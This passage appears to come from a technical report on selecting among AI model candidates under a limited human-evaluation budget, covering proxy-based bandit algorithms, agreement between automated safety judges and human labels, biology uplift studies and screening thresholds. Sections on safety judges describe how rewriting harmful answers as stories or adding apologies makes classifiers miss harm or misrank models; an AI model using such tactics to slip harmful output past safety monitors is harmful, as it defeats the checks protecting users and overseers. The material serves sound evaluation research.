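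Ao and colleagues have posted two versions of the paper under the same title, and the current one is dated 4 November 2026. It reports a test of PP-LUCB with four configurations. The intervals always contained the true values, but none of the 1,000 runs had stopped after 2,000 rounds.

The earlier version by Ao and colleagues has more encouraging results. In one test, the algorithm chose between three set-ups for sorting customer-support tickets by priority, with human grades for about 10% of the cases. It chose correctly in all 40 trials, each limited to 200 cases. But by that version's own formula, the intervals would still have been wider than the entire scale after 200 cases. The test is therefore evidence that the corrected averages can rank options well when the best one leads by 0.17, but it doesn't show that the guarantee can be met with a practical number of cases.

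The algorithm did much worse when the options were close. Among six chatbots, it identified the one that people preferred in 32% of 40 trials, compared with 17% for random guessing. Among six designs for a support queue, it chose one of the two tied for best in 75% of trials when people graded about 6% of the cases, and in 85% when they graded about half. A developer with a few hundred grades can use the corrected averages to choose a model, but should not claim 95% confidence in the choice.

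### One human label for several models

The current version of the paper adds a way to save human effort when one label can be used to grade several models. For example, if a person labels what a bank customer is asking for, that label can be used to grade every model that sorted the same query.

Ao and colleagues tested this on 385 banking queries, using two models, Fable and Astra, with two prompts each. All four combinations gave the same answer to 338 of the queries. Those queries could not affect the ranking, whatever the correct answers were, so only the other 47 were worth labelling. Finding a combination within one percentage point of the best took an average of 222 labels when sampling randomly from all the queries, and 28 when sampling only from those 47. Including the cost of generating the answers, the saving was 82%.

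A safety team could do something similar for refusals. Experts could label 100 requests as dangerous or harmless, using 200 units of the budget, and the team could score the refusal decisions of all 20 candidates against those labels. Labeling the requests separately for each candidate would use 4,000 units. Experts' judgments can't be reused this way when they have to grade how much a particular answer would help an attacker, because each grade applies only to that answer.

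Evaluators who skip the queries on which the models agree also won't learn whether the models are all wrong, as when all 20 candidates comply with the same dangerous request. The method is therefore suitable for choosing the best candidate but not for clearing it for release.

### Cheap scores that remove noise

A proxy can also reduce the number of human grades needed without directly helping to rank the candidates. *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* (Ma, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses the proxy as a control variate, much as the human-minus-judge correction does. If the proxy and the human grades have correlation $\rho$ across one model's answers, the remaining variance is $1-\rho^2$ of the original. A correlation of 0.8 therefore removes 64% of the variance and, in the ideal case, the need for 64% of the human grades.

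This correlation differs from the one between candidates' average proxy scores and average true scores, which determines how well a proxy ranks them. In one simulation, Ma and colleagues gave the best option the lowest average proxy score and the worst option the highest. The proxy still saved measurements once its correlation with the true results within each option reached about 0.4. At zero correlation, using the proxy took more measurements than ignoring it.

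The method assumes that the developer knows each candidate's average proxy score, which is reasonable if the developer can run the proxy on thousands of answers. It also assumes that every costly measurement comes with a proxy score for the same case and that the two follow a joint normal distribution. The correlation between them can be unknown, but plugging in an estimate is risky because an overestimate would make the algorithm, PROBE, stop sampling too early. PROBE instead uses a cautious upper limit on the variance that the proxy doesn't explain. In each round, it measures the remaining candidates more precisely and drops those too far behind.

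Ma and colleagues tested PROBE on data from car-loan applications. It had to determine which of two pricing rules earned more, using a simulation of whether each applicant would accept an offer:

| Proxy | Correlation with revenue under each rule | Costly measurements | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 105,200 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with examples in its prompt | 0.28 and 0.01 | 101,700 | 3.3% |
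| GPT-5.5, with examples in its prompt | 0.26 and 0.33 | 95,600 | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on past loans | 0.73 and 0.71 | 52,000 | 50.5% |
| TabPFN, a model for tables of data | 0.82 and 0.76 | 40,600 | 61.4% |

PROBE chose the better rule in all 3,000 repetitions with every proxy. The general-purpose language models saved little when given only a few examples. Fine-tuning helped much more, but the researchers had 50,000 past loan applications to train on, and few developers have that many expert safety grades.

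Even with the largest saving, choosing between two options still required more than 40,000 costly measurements. With 20 candidates and the settings from the loan experiment, PROBE would need 519 human grades per candidate just to set its first variance limits. That total of 10,380 far exceeds the developer's budget of 450 grades.

*Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea for a different goal. Its algorithm is designed to minimise *regret*, here the total reward lost by using worse options during the test, and does not stop to select a best option. It estimates average proxy scores from a finite sample, so it does not require their exact values.

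In one experiment, the algorithm chose between GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for answering exam questions. The proxy was whether a free model, Llama 3.1 70B, answered the same questions correctly. This result indicates which questions are hard, which helps separate a model's ability from its luck with the questions. It contains no information about which model is best, because it is the same whichever of the three the algorithm tries. The average $\rho^2$ was 0.146, and regret fell roughly in proportion. These models are now old, but a safety team could use the same method by checking how an earlier model handled each prompt.

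### Finding the Pareto front

With several objectives, the task is to identify the candidates on the Pareto front. *Pareto Set Identification With Posterior Sampling* (2024) notes that this reduces to best-arm identification with only one objective.

*Optimal computing budget allocation* is a family of rules for dividing a fixed number of simulations between options, like the rule in the semiconductor-factory example. With several objectives, more simulations should go to the options whose place on the front is uncertain. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) describes a procedure that always picks the option whose next measurement is most likely to change the observed front.

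Suppose people have evaluated three models once on each of two objectives, with a standard error of 0.10, and the developer has no other information:

| Model | Honesty | Biology | On the observed front? | Chance that this is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | Yes | 3% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | Yes | 11% |
| C | 0.58 | 0.70 | No | 57% |

C is more likely than not to belong on the Pareto front, even though B appears to dominate it. C needs to beat B on only one objective, and their honesty scores are almost equal.

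One more honesty evaluation of either B or C has a 39% chance of changing the observed front. A biology evaluation of either has an 8% chance, and another evaluation of A has almost none. The next evaluation should therefore measure the honesty of B or C. A fourth model at (0.20, 0.20) would get no further testing, because it is clearly off the front.

The rule does not account for evaluation costs, which may differ between candidates. *Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) studies how to find the front on a fixed budget when some language-model configurations cost more to evaluate than others. Its measure of difficulty combines the cost of the unresolved configurations with how close they are to being misclassified. The paper also assumes no exact ties, since no amount of testing can reliably settle them.

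If the developer also requires at least 0.50 on both objectives, A is probably not worth releasing despite its place on the front. *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback* (Kone, Kaufmann and Richert, 2025) presents an algorithm for finding the front among options that meet such minimums. The algorithm needed significantly fewer measurements than first finding every option that meets the minimums and then comparing those.

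Separating the two steps can waste evaluations on questions that don't affect the choice. Suppose one model scores (0.52, 0.51) and another scores (0.85, 0.90). Establishing whether the first model meets both minimums would take many evaluations, but the developer can reject it without knowing because the second is so much better.

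## How closely do automated safety checks agree with human results?

Automated safety checks agree with people on easy cases but sometimes do little better than chance on hard ones. They can differ from human results in two ways. An automated judge may grade an output differently from a person who reads it, and a benchmark score may not match the real-world outcome it stands for, such as whether a novice can carry out a laboratory procedure. Correcting the judge with a random sample of human grades fixes only the first problem, because the graders see the model's answers but not what somebody later does with them.

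### Judges and people reading the same answers

The most pessimistic evidence on the first gap comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared the verdicts of four judges built for safety testing with 6,642 human labels. The study put 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models (models that anyone can download), using five established methods of getting models to comply. People labeled the answers on a scale from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the study counted 3 or more as harmful.

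The four judges were right 53% to 57% of the time on average, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Half of the 2,746 answers were harmful, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would be right 50% of the time. Moving the cut-off between "harmless" and "harmful" would not have helped much. For one judge and one model, the chance that a harmful answer scored higher than a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64% across the methods.

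These results apply only to hard cases. To save effort, the researchers showed people only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. According to the paper, people considered only 1,437 of these 6,642 answers (22%) harmful. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are plain refusals that a judge gets right 99% of the time and 100 are hard cases that it gets right 57% of the time. The judge's overall accuracy is 95%. But if all 20 candidates refuse the obvious requests, they differ mainly in the hard cases, so their ranking depends mostly on judgments that are right only 57% of the time.

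Using several judges doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. One judge was right on 54% of answers overall but on only 17% of those that the other three all got wrong. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels.

False alarms also add up when an automated test makes many attempts. In one comparison, the attack method with the highest success rate according to the automated judge had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. This method makes far more attempts than the others, and one flagged answer is enough to count as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 52% of requests after 727 attempts at each. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping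 at the first.

All four judges date from 2024, and a current frontier model might do much better. Xu and colleagues, for instance, found a strong preference for elaborate answers in GPT-4o-mini but not in frontier judges. A developer could test its own judge by having it score the same labelled answers, which the researchers have released.

### Do the errors differ between models?

A judge with a high error rate can still rank candidates correctly if it makes the same errors on all of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that one judge's error rate differed between models. On undisguised harmful requests, the judge was right about 45% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. These figures do not show which model the errors favor, because a judge can be wrong by missing harm or by raising false alarms.

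In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) measured missed harmful answers and false alarms separately. They took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People who hadn't seen the original labels labelled the new versions, and their labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had changed the style but not whether the answers were harmful. The list format slightly improved the accuracy of all four automated judges. The story format increased the share of harmful answers that three of them missed, by as much as 24 percentage points.

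To see what this could do to a ranking, suppose candidate A writes in the original style and gives harmful answers to 20% of requests. Candidate B writes everything as a story and gives harmful answers to 40%. With the error rates that Eiras and colleagues measured, the judges would report the following:

| Judge | Harmful answers missed (original, story) | False alarms (original, story) | Reported harm rate for A | Reported harm rate for B |
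|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12%, 36% | 22%, 14% | 35% | 34% |
| ShieldGemma | 50%, 70% | 10%, 4% | 18% | 14% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4%, 2% | 12%, 18% | 29% | 50% |
| WildGuard | 2%, 12% | 12%, 6% | 29% | 39% |

B is twice as dangerous, yet two of the four judges rate it as safer. This example is extreme, because fine-tuned versions of one model will rarely differ so much in style. The error rates are also rough. They are based on 50 harmful answers, so a difference of 24 percentage points is only 12 answers.

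Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 automated judges that compare two answers and pick the safer one. They used 2,303 pairs of answers, each labelled by three people. In one test, judges compared an answer with a copy that was identical except for an opening apology, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time, which is the source of the paper's headline figure that an apology can shift preferences by up to 98%. Another judge, Command R, strongly preferred the copy without the apology.

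Tests with identical answers are a poor guide to real comparisons, where the judge can also consider other differences. In a second test, the researchers compared answers from two different models and added an apology to every answer from one of them. This changed that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points, and by only about one point with two of the judges. A 15-point shift can still reverse a close result. If people would prefer model A's answers to model B's in 55% of pairs, a judge with this bias could report 40% when B habitually apologises.

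The order of the two answers mattered even more, changing win rates by up to about 30 points. A developer can cancel most of that effect by judging each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, but has no similar fix for the effect of apologies, which are part of how a model writes. Making an answer longer without changing its meaning changed win rates by no more than about two points, although sensitivity to length is often cited as a weakness of judges.

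The judges agreed with the majority of the three human labels 62% to 71% of the time, and those that agreed more often were not reliably less sensitive to apologies or order. Testing only for agreement can therefore miss this kind of bias. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also formed a panel of three judges, two of which had opposite preferences about order. The panel was less biased than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected its verdicts. The judges were current in 2024, so these effects may differ in size for newer judges.

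### Where cheap automated tests rank models well

The favourable evidence comes from models that differ a lot in safety. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) compared a quick automated test with a very slow one on 33 small models. The quick test made each of 300 harmful requests once, in plain words. The slow test used six automated attack methods, for a total of 727 attempts at each request. On one H100 chip, the quick test took about a second per request and the slow test took 1,731 seconds.

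The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.94 across model families, and the tests put about 92% of pairs of models in the same order. The cheap test was much worse at predicting the failure rate than at ranking models, because most models complied with fewer than 5% of the plain requests. Among versions of Llama 3, it still ranked the models well, but its $R^2$ was about 0.38, below the recommended minimum of 0.8 for a cheap source.

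Beyer and colleagues also tested one Llama model after different amounts of safety training, which is close to a developer's problem of choosing between checkpoints. Plain requests again gave the best ranking of the three low-compute tests they tried. This ranking required at least 50 requests because smaller sets often produced no failures for the safer models.

However, this agreement is between two automated tests, and no person graded the answers. Both tests used the same two classifiers to decide what counted as harmful, and both classifiers were among the judges that did badly in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. If a model's style leads them to misjudge its answers, the error affects its score on both tests and can make the tests agree more closely. A developer can use this result to run fewer expensive automated attacks, such as those OpenAI ran on Astra's safeguards, but the result is weak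 evidence about what human red-teamers would find.

Small differences between automated scores may also come from the test itself. In *Position*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) point out that if a model fails 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from 42% to 58%. They also ran one attack on one model under several reasonable technical settings, such as different numerical precision or prompt formatting, and the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Using the same settings for all 20 candidates should remove much of the settings' effect on a ranking, but a candidate might still meet a fixed pass mark under one set of settings and miss it under another.

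### From benchmark scores to laboratory work

The best evidence on the second gap comes from two studies that gave biology novices access to language models. Hong and colleagues had the novices work in a laboratory, while Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) had them answer questions and solve problems on a computer.

| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
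|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 with models, 76 with the internet only | 10 who alternated between the two conditions, 47 who each had one condition |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Outcome | Completing three core laboratory tasks | Accuracy on eight sets of biology tasks |
| Internet only | 6.6% | About 5% |
| With models | 5.2% | Over 17% |
| Effect of the models, with 95% interval | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

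The abstract of the computer-based study describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they rise faster than accuracy. Accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, and at a baseline of 5% the odds ratio's interval corresponds to a rise of roughly 2.4- to 5.3-fold. The most comparable laboratory figure is the pooled estimate mentioned earlier, a 1.4-fold increase (0.74 to 2.62). The two intervals barely overlap, so the benefit was probably smaller in the laboratory.

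It is hard to say how much smaller, because only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Partial progress looked better in the group with models, which had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without. That was the only individual task with a significant difference, so it could be a chance result.

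Differences between the models can't explain much of the gap, since both studies took place in 2025 and offered many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Hong and colleagues suggest two other explanations.

Biology benchmarks consist of questions that experts wrote in technical language. An expert who gets a flawed answer may notice the flaw or know what to ask next, but a novice may not. The models in the trial often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models requested materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Some laboratory skills may also be easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

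The other explanation is that the participants did not use the models as effectively as they could have. For example, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. However, participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

Zhang and colleagues found signs of the same difficulty in computer-based tasks. On most of the task sets, the best model alone scored higher than novices who had access to several models. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills, the model scored 0.605 and the novices scored 0.422. The novices still outscored human experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores.

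Models gave no advantage on one of the eight task sets, a long virology problem on which novices scored 0.534 with models and 0.582 without. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to find. The benefit an uplift study measures can therefore depend on what the control group receives. Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results carry over to laboratory work.

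Refusal rates may be misleading too. In the computer-based study, 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. This is a reason to test safeguards with persistent users as well as with single requests, but it doesn't prove that the safeguards failed, because participants may not have mentioned every refusal.

Neither study shows whether benchmarks rank models correctly, because participants could use several models. Benchmarks might still identify the most dangerous candidate even if they overstate how much models help novices in the laboratory. Researchers would need to run a separate, comparable trial of each model to find out.

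### High scores and mixed ratings for one model

Anthropic's release document for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains automated scores and expert ratings for the same model. The two products are one model with different safeguards, and Mythos 5.1 has the looser ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares the automated biology scores with marks for "notable" capability:

| Automated test | Score | Mark for notable capability |
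|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 0.81 | Above 0.80 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | All criteria met for 1 of 10 pathogens | All 10 pathogens |

The human results were more moderate. Experts in biology and chemistry worked with the model on dangerous scenarios and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). No expert gave it a 4. The biology experts' median rating was 2 (specific advice that saves an expert time), and those who had also tested the previous model, Mythos 5, rated the new one as equal or worse.

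Anthropic concluded that the model might significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons, but that it could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. The second conclusion depends heavily on the human testing. The model matched the best of 57 specialists on an automated RNA design task, but experts who worked with it on open-ended problems found that it rarely had new ideas and made over-optimistic plans until somebody challenged them. An automated test with a clear objective and a fixed score gives little information about either weakness.

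The automated scores were high and the experts found meaningful uplift, so the scores would have been useful for deciding whether to test this model with people, but they would have been a poor substitute for the experts' ratings. The outside *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the human specialists had 2 to 10 times more resources for the RNA task than the model did. The automated scores could therefore also be too low, since a larger computing budget might have raised the model's score on that task.

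Anthropic doubts that the DNA-screening test is a meaningful proxy for whether the designs would work biologically, and plans to stop using it. The automatic scoring can reject approaches that might succeed and pass designs that would not function. A developer that used the test's scores to choose candidates for expert testing might overlook a capable model because the model solved the problem in a way the scoring did not allow for.

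Even a test that its developer trusts can be too coarse to rank similar models. Anthropic recently updated its version of the virology test with images. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, so a developer should not use them to choose which of the two models to send to experts.

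### When the experts disagree

Optimisation methods usually treat the expensive measurement, here the human evaluation, as the truth, perhaps with some random error. The chemistry ratings for Mythos 5.1 show how large that error can be. Two of the three experts rated the model 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third rated it 0, a very weak assistant. The average was 2.

If the three ratings are independent measurements of one true value, their average has a standard error of about 1 point. Reducing that to a quarter of a point would take about 48 experts, while the outside review estimates that Anthropic may have used fewer than ten across all its expert testing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 1-point standard error becomes 0.25, compared with the 0.10 assumed for a human evaluation in the 20-candidate example. In that example, a human honesty score of 0.80 raised the prediction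 for checkpoint A from 0.60 to 0.76. With a standard error of 0.25, the same score would raise it only to about 0.68.

Some of this error cancels if the same experts rate every candidate, because a harsh expert will tend to lower all the scores. If different experts rate different candidates, the error can distort the ranking. For example, two-thirds of experts might give a candidate a 3 and one-third might give it a 0. If two such identical candidates were each rated by a single expert, they would receive different ratings 44% of the time.

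However, the experts may not have been measuring the same thing. Each rating was for a scenario that an expert had developed with the model, and Anthropic notes that users who know how to challenge the model catch more of its errors. The 0 and the 3s could therefore all accurately describe how much the model helped a particular person with a particular problem. More experts would then give a better estimate of the average, but for misuse, the developer may care more about the people the model helps most. It has to decide which of these results an automated check should predict before it can measure the check's accuracy.

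Agreement among people also depends on what they are judging. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers reviewed 90 assignments from hired labellers and agreed with 95% of their verdicts on whether an answer was harmful. But the labellers were judging whether the model had complied, so an answer could count as harmful even if its instructions would never work. Judging compliance is much easier than judging uplift, which is how far an answer would advance a real attack. A developer can get consistent human labels for refusals from a small panel, but should expect ratings of uplift to be much less consistent.

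Disagreement between people also limits how well any automated check can appear to perform. Suppose experts choose between two verdicts, and each is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two experts would agree on 68% of answers, and a perfect judge would agree with either of them on only 80%. A judge that agrees with one expert on 70% of answers might be about as good as a second expert. Against the majority verdict of three such experts, a perfect judge would reach about 90%. If the people who labelled the pairs for Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant were that reliable, human error would explain only part of the judges' shortfall.

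Graders can also miss a real difference. Anthropic describes an exercise in which five biologists, two plant-disease specialists and three generalists, each worked with a language-model expert to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist plan beat one of the specialist plans on every measure. Anthropic and its partner interpret this as evidence that the model largely made up for the generalists' lack of expertise. The graders may also have missed flaws that only a field trial would reveal, and five plans are too few to rule that out.

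A random sample of human grades can't correct an error that all the graders share. If they all overlook the same flaw, collecting more grades will make the corrected score more precise but not more accurate.

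## What errors arise when an imperfect check decides which models people test?

An imperfect check makes the highest-scoring models look better than they are, and it lets some dangerous models through without human testing. Both errors occur even if the check is right on average, and both can get worse when developers train or select models to do well on it.

### Why the top scorer disappoints

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. A high estimate usually reflects both quality and luck, so picking the highest one favours lucky options. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, if three options are equally good and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1, the winner's estimate is about 0.85 too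 high on average. With 30 options, it is about 2 too high.

The effect shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than the original paper reported. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler raised the figure for average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 in the case of three options, each better than the next by one standard deviation of the error.

Suppose the 20 candidates' automated and human honesty scores are both normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5. The best of 20 automated scores averages 1.87. The expected human score $H$ for a model with automated score $A$ is

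$$E[H\mid A] = \rho A$$

so the winner's human score averages only 0.93. If honesty scores have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.20, as in the earlier examples, the winner would average about 0.97 on the check and 0.79 with people. With a pass mark of 0.85, it would look safe but would probably fail.

Multiplying each score by $\rho$ is called *shrinkage* because it pulls the scores towards the mean. It corrects the forecast, but if every candidate has the same $\rho$, it leaves the ranking unchanged, so a good candidate that the check ranked fifteenth stays fifteenth. Similarly, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, explains that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, which does not mean that the choice was bad.

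Shrinkage can change the ranking if the check is more reliable for some candidates than for others. Suppose model A has an automated score of 1.6, and the correlation between automated and human scores is 0.9 for models like it. Model B has a score of 1.9 and a correlation of 0.5. Multiplying each score by its correlation gives forecasts of 1.44 for A and 0.95 for B, so A moves ahead. But the developer needs enough human results to estimate both correlations, and six pairs of scores would not be enough.

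If people test only the six candidates with the highest automated scores, the best of the 20 will be missing from the six about a third of the time. But the six usually include a good alternative, so with accurate human results the best of them still averages about 1.7, compared with 1.87 if people test all 20. A good alternative does not offset the harm if a developer overlooks a dangerous model and releases it.

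### How much of the winner's score is luck?

Some of the luck comes from having a limited number of test questions. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues estimated the effect of this luck on 14 AI benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). They repeatedly drew a random subset of the tasks, ranked the models on it and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the average excess to the size of the full benchmark and subtracted it from the leader's score.

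The corrections to the first-place score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, the correction lowered the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%, and 13 of the 173 models were too close to separate from the top. When Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of the tasks and checked their scores on the other half, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

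Simulations in *Valuing Winners* (2026) show that the bias is largest with small samples, noisy measurements and near-ties, but that some corrections then make the winner's score too low. When one option is clearly ahead, the uncorrected score is often more accurate than the corrected one.

A model's answers also vary from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that judging Llama 3.1 8B on one answer per prompt gave a different verdict from the majority of 20 answers on about 7.5% of prompts. With three answers per prompt, the verdict differed on 5%. Repeating runs can remove much of this noise, but neither repetition nor the correction by Xu and colleagues can remove a bias towards particular candidates.

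### Missed dangers and wasted tests

Now suppose the developer wants to find dangerous models. Two of the 20 would fail a human test of resistance to misuse in biology. The check catches 80% of such models and wrongly flags 30% of the others. On average, it sorts the candidates as follows:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would fail human testing | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Would pass human testing | 5.4 | 12.6 | 18 |
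| Total | 7 | 13 | 20 |

Testing the seven flagged models costs 350 units, compared with 1,000 for all 20. Fewer than a quarter of the flagged models are dangerous, so most of the tests find no danger. This alone does not make the check faulty, because dangerous models are more than twice as common in the flagged group as among all candidates.

Suppose a check has a 20% chance of missing each of two dangerous models, so it misses 0.4 on average. If its errors on the two are independent, it has a 36% chance of missing at least one and a 4% chance of missing both. But if the models come from the same fine-tuning run and the check has the same blind spot for both, it might either catch both or miss both. The average would still be 0.4, but the chance of missing both would rise to 20%.

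### Setting the threshold from the costs

A developer can catch more dangerous models by flagging more candidates, but it then pays for more human tests. Let $p$ be the probability that a model is dangerous, $c$ the cost of a human test and $L$ the loss from missing a dangerous model. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for human review that, in this notation, recommends a test if

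$$p > \frac{c}{L} + r_H$$

where $r_H$ is the probability that an error remains after the review. If a test costs 50 units, a miss costs 2,000 and human testers make no mistakes, people should test any model with more than a 2.5% chance of being dangerous. If $r_H$ is 1%, the threshold rises to 3.5%, because a less reliable test is worth less.

Medical screening uses a similar threshold, $1/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false alarm. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) derives it by comparing the expected losses from treating and not treating a patient. It counts a loss from treatment only when the patient is healthy, whereas a human safety test costs the same whether or not the model is dangerous. The difference between the two thresholds is small when $r$ is large. At $r = 40$, the medical threshold is 2.4% and the safety-testing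 threshold is 2.5%.

To see how the best threshold depends on the cost of a miss, suppose the check's scores follow bell curves of equal width for dangerous and safe models. Moving the threshold then gives these results for the 20 candidates, with costs in units:

| Share of dangerous models caught | Share of safe models flagged | Human tests | Dangerous models missed | Total cost if a miss costs 500 | If a miss costs 2,000 | If a miss costs 5,000 |
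|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 627 | 2,127 | 5,127 |
| 80% | 30% | 7.0 | 0.4 | **550** | 1,150 | 2,350 |
| 95% | 61% | 12.9 | 0.1 | 694 | **844** | 1,144 |
| 100% (test everyone) | 100% | 20.0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | **1,000** |

If the loss from a miss is 5,000 units, only 100 times the cost of a human test, testing every model is the cheapest of the four options. A dangerous model could cause far greater harm than that, so increasing the testing budget is often better than choosing the threshold more carefully. If the budget is fixed, the developer can rank possible tests by $pL/c$ and work down the list until the money runs out.

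These rules need calibrated probabilities, not raw scores. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) notes that a threshold based on the relative severity of errors is optimal only if the probabilities are calibrated. In an example from *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026), missing a disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, so a patient should be flagged if the chance of disease is above one-third. An overconfident program puts one patient's chance at 23% when it is actually 40%, and so passes the patient as healthy.

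Some models are so likely to be safe, and others so likely to be dangerous, that a human test is not worth its cost. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) describes a policy that automatically accepts the lowest-risk cases, automatically rejects the highest-risk ones and sends the rest to people. Suppose a human test costs 50 units, releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 2,000 and wrongly rejecting a safe one causes a loss of 200. People should then test models whose chance of being dangerous is between 50/2,000 = 2.5% and 1 − 50/200 = 75%. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can also skip further testing of a model that is likely to be dangerous by recommending safeguards without asking for a Deep Dive.

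### How errors add up over several objectives

Suppose that for each of the three safety objectives, two of the 20 models are dangerous, and the checks have the same error rates as before. The checks then flag an average of 21 cases for human evaluation, three more than the developer's budget allows. They also miss an average of 1.2 dangerous cases, and if their errors are independent, the chance of missing at least one is 74%.

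False alarms accumulate too. If the check's errors are independent across objectives, a model that is safe on all three has a 66% chance of at least one flag. If any flag triggers testing on every objective, people will fully test most of the candidates. Testing only the flagged objective takes fewer evaluations, but it could miss a biology danger in a model flagged only for honesty.

About 3% of the models that pass a given check are dangerous on that objective. If passing the other checks doesn't change this, a model that passes all three has at most about a 9% chance of being dangerous on at least one objective, which is the sum of the three risks. This limit holds however the dangers are related. A developer that wants the total below 5% could aim for about 1.7% on each objective, or allow more risk on an objective where the harm would be smaller.

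### Why flagged models cannot reveal the miss rate

If people test only the seven flagged models and find two dangerous ones, the developer learns that the check raised five false alarms. The developer learns nothing directly about the 13 models that passed, because the results would be the same whether none or five of them were dangerous.

Medical researchers call the resulting mistake *partial verification bias*. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give an example with a heart scan. Of 2,688 patients, 471 went on to have the invasive test that settles whether they have coronary artery disease:

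| Scan result | Patients | Had the invasive test | Had the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,423 | 427 | 195 |
| Negative | 1,265 | 44 | 5 |

Among patients with a confirmed disease, the scan caught 195 of 200, or 97.5%. But doctors had followed up far fewer negative results than positive ones. If the 44 patients they followed up after a negative scan are typical of all 1,265 with that result, about 144 of the 1,265 had the disease. The same calculation suggests that about 650 of the 1,423 patients with a positive scan had it, so the scan caught only about 82% of cases.

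Even the 82% figure assumes that the data record all of the doctors' reasons for choosing whom to test, and they may not. Arifin and Yusof get 71% with a method that allows for unrecorded reasons. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing its audit sample at random from the models that passed.

Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, propose this design for algorithms that search medical records for rare outcomes. People review every flagged case and a random sample of the others. If $N$ cases passed, people audit $m$ of them and find $k$ misses, the estimated total number of misses is

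$$\frac{N}{m}\,k$$

If the developer audits four of its 13 passed models and finds one dangerous, the estimate is 13/4 × 1 = 3.25 dangerous models among the 13. If it finds none, the estimate is zero. Because a single result can change the estimate this much when so few models are audited, the upper limit matters more than the estimate.

### What a clean audit can prove

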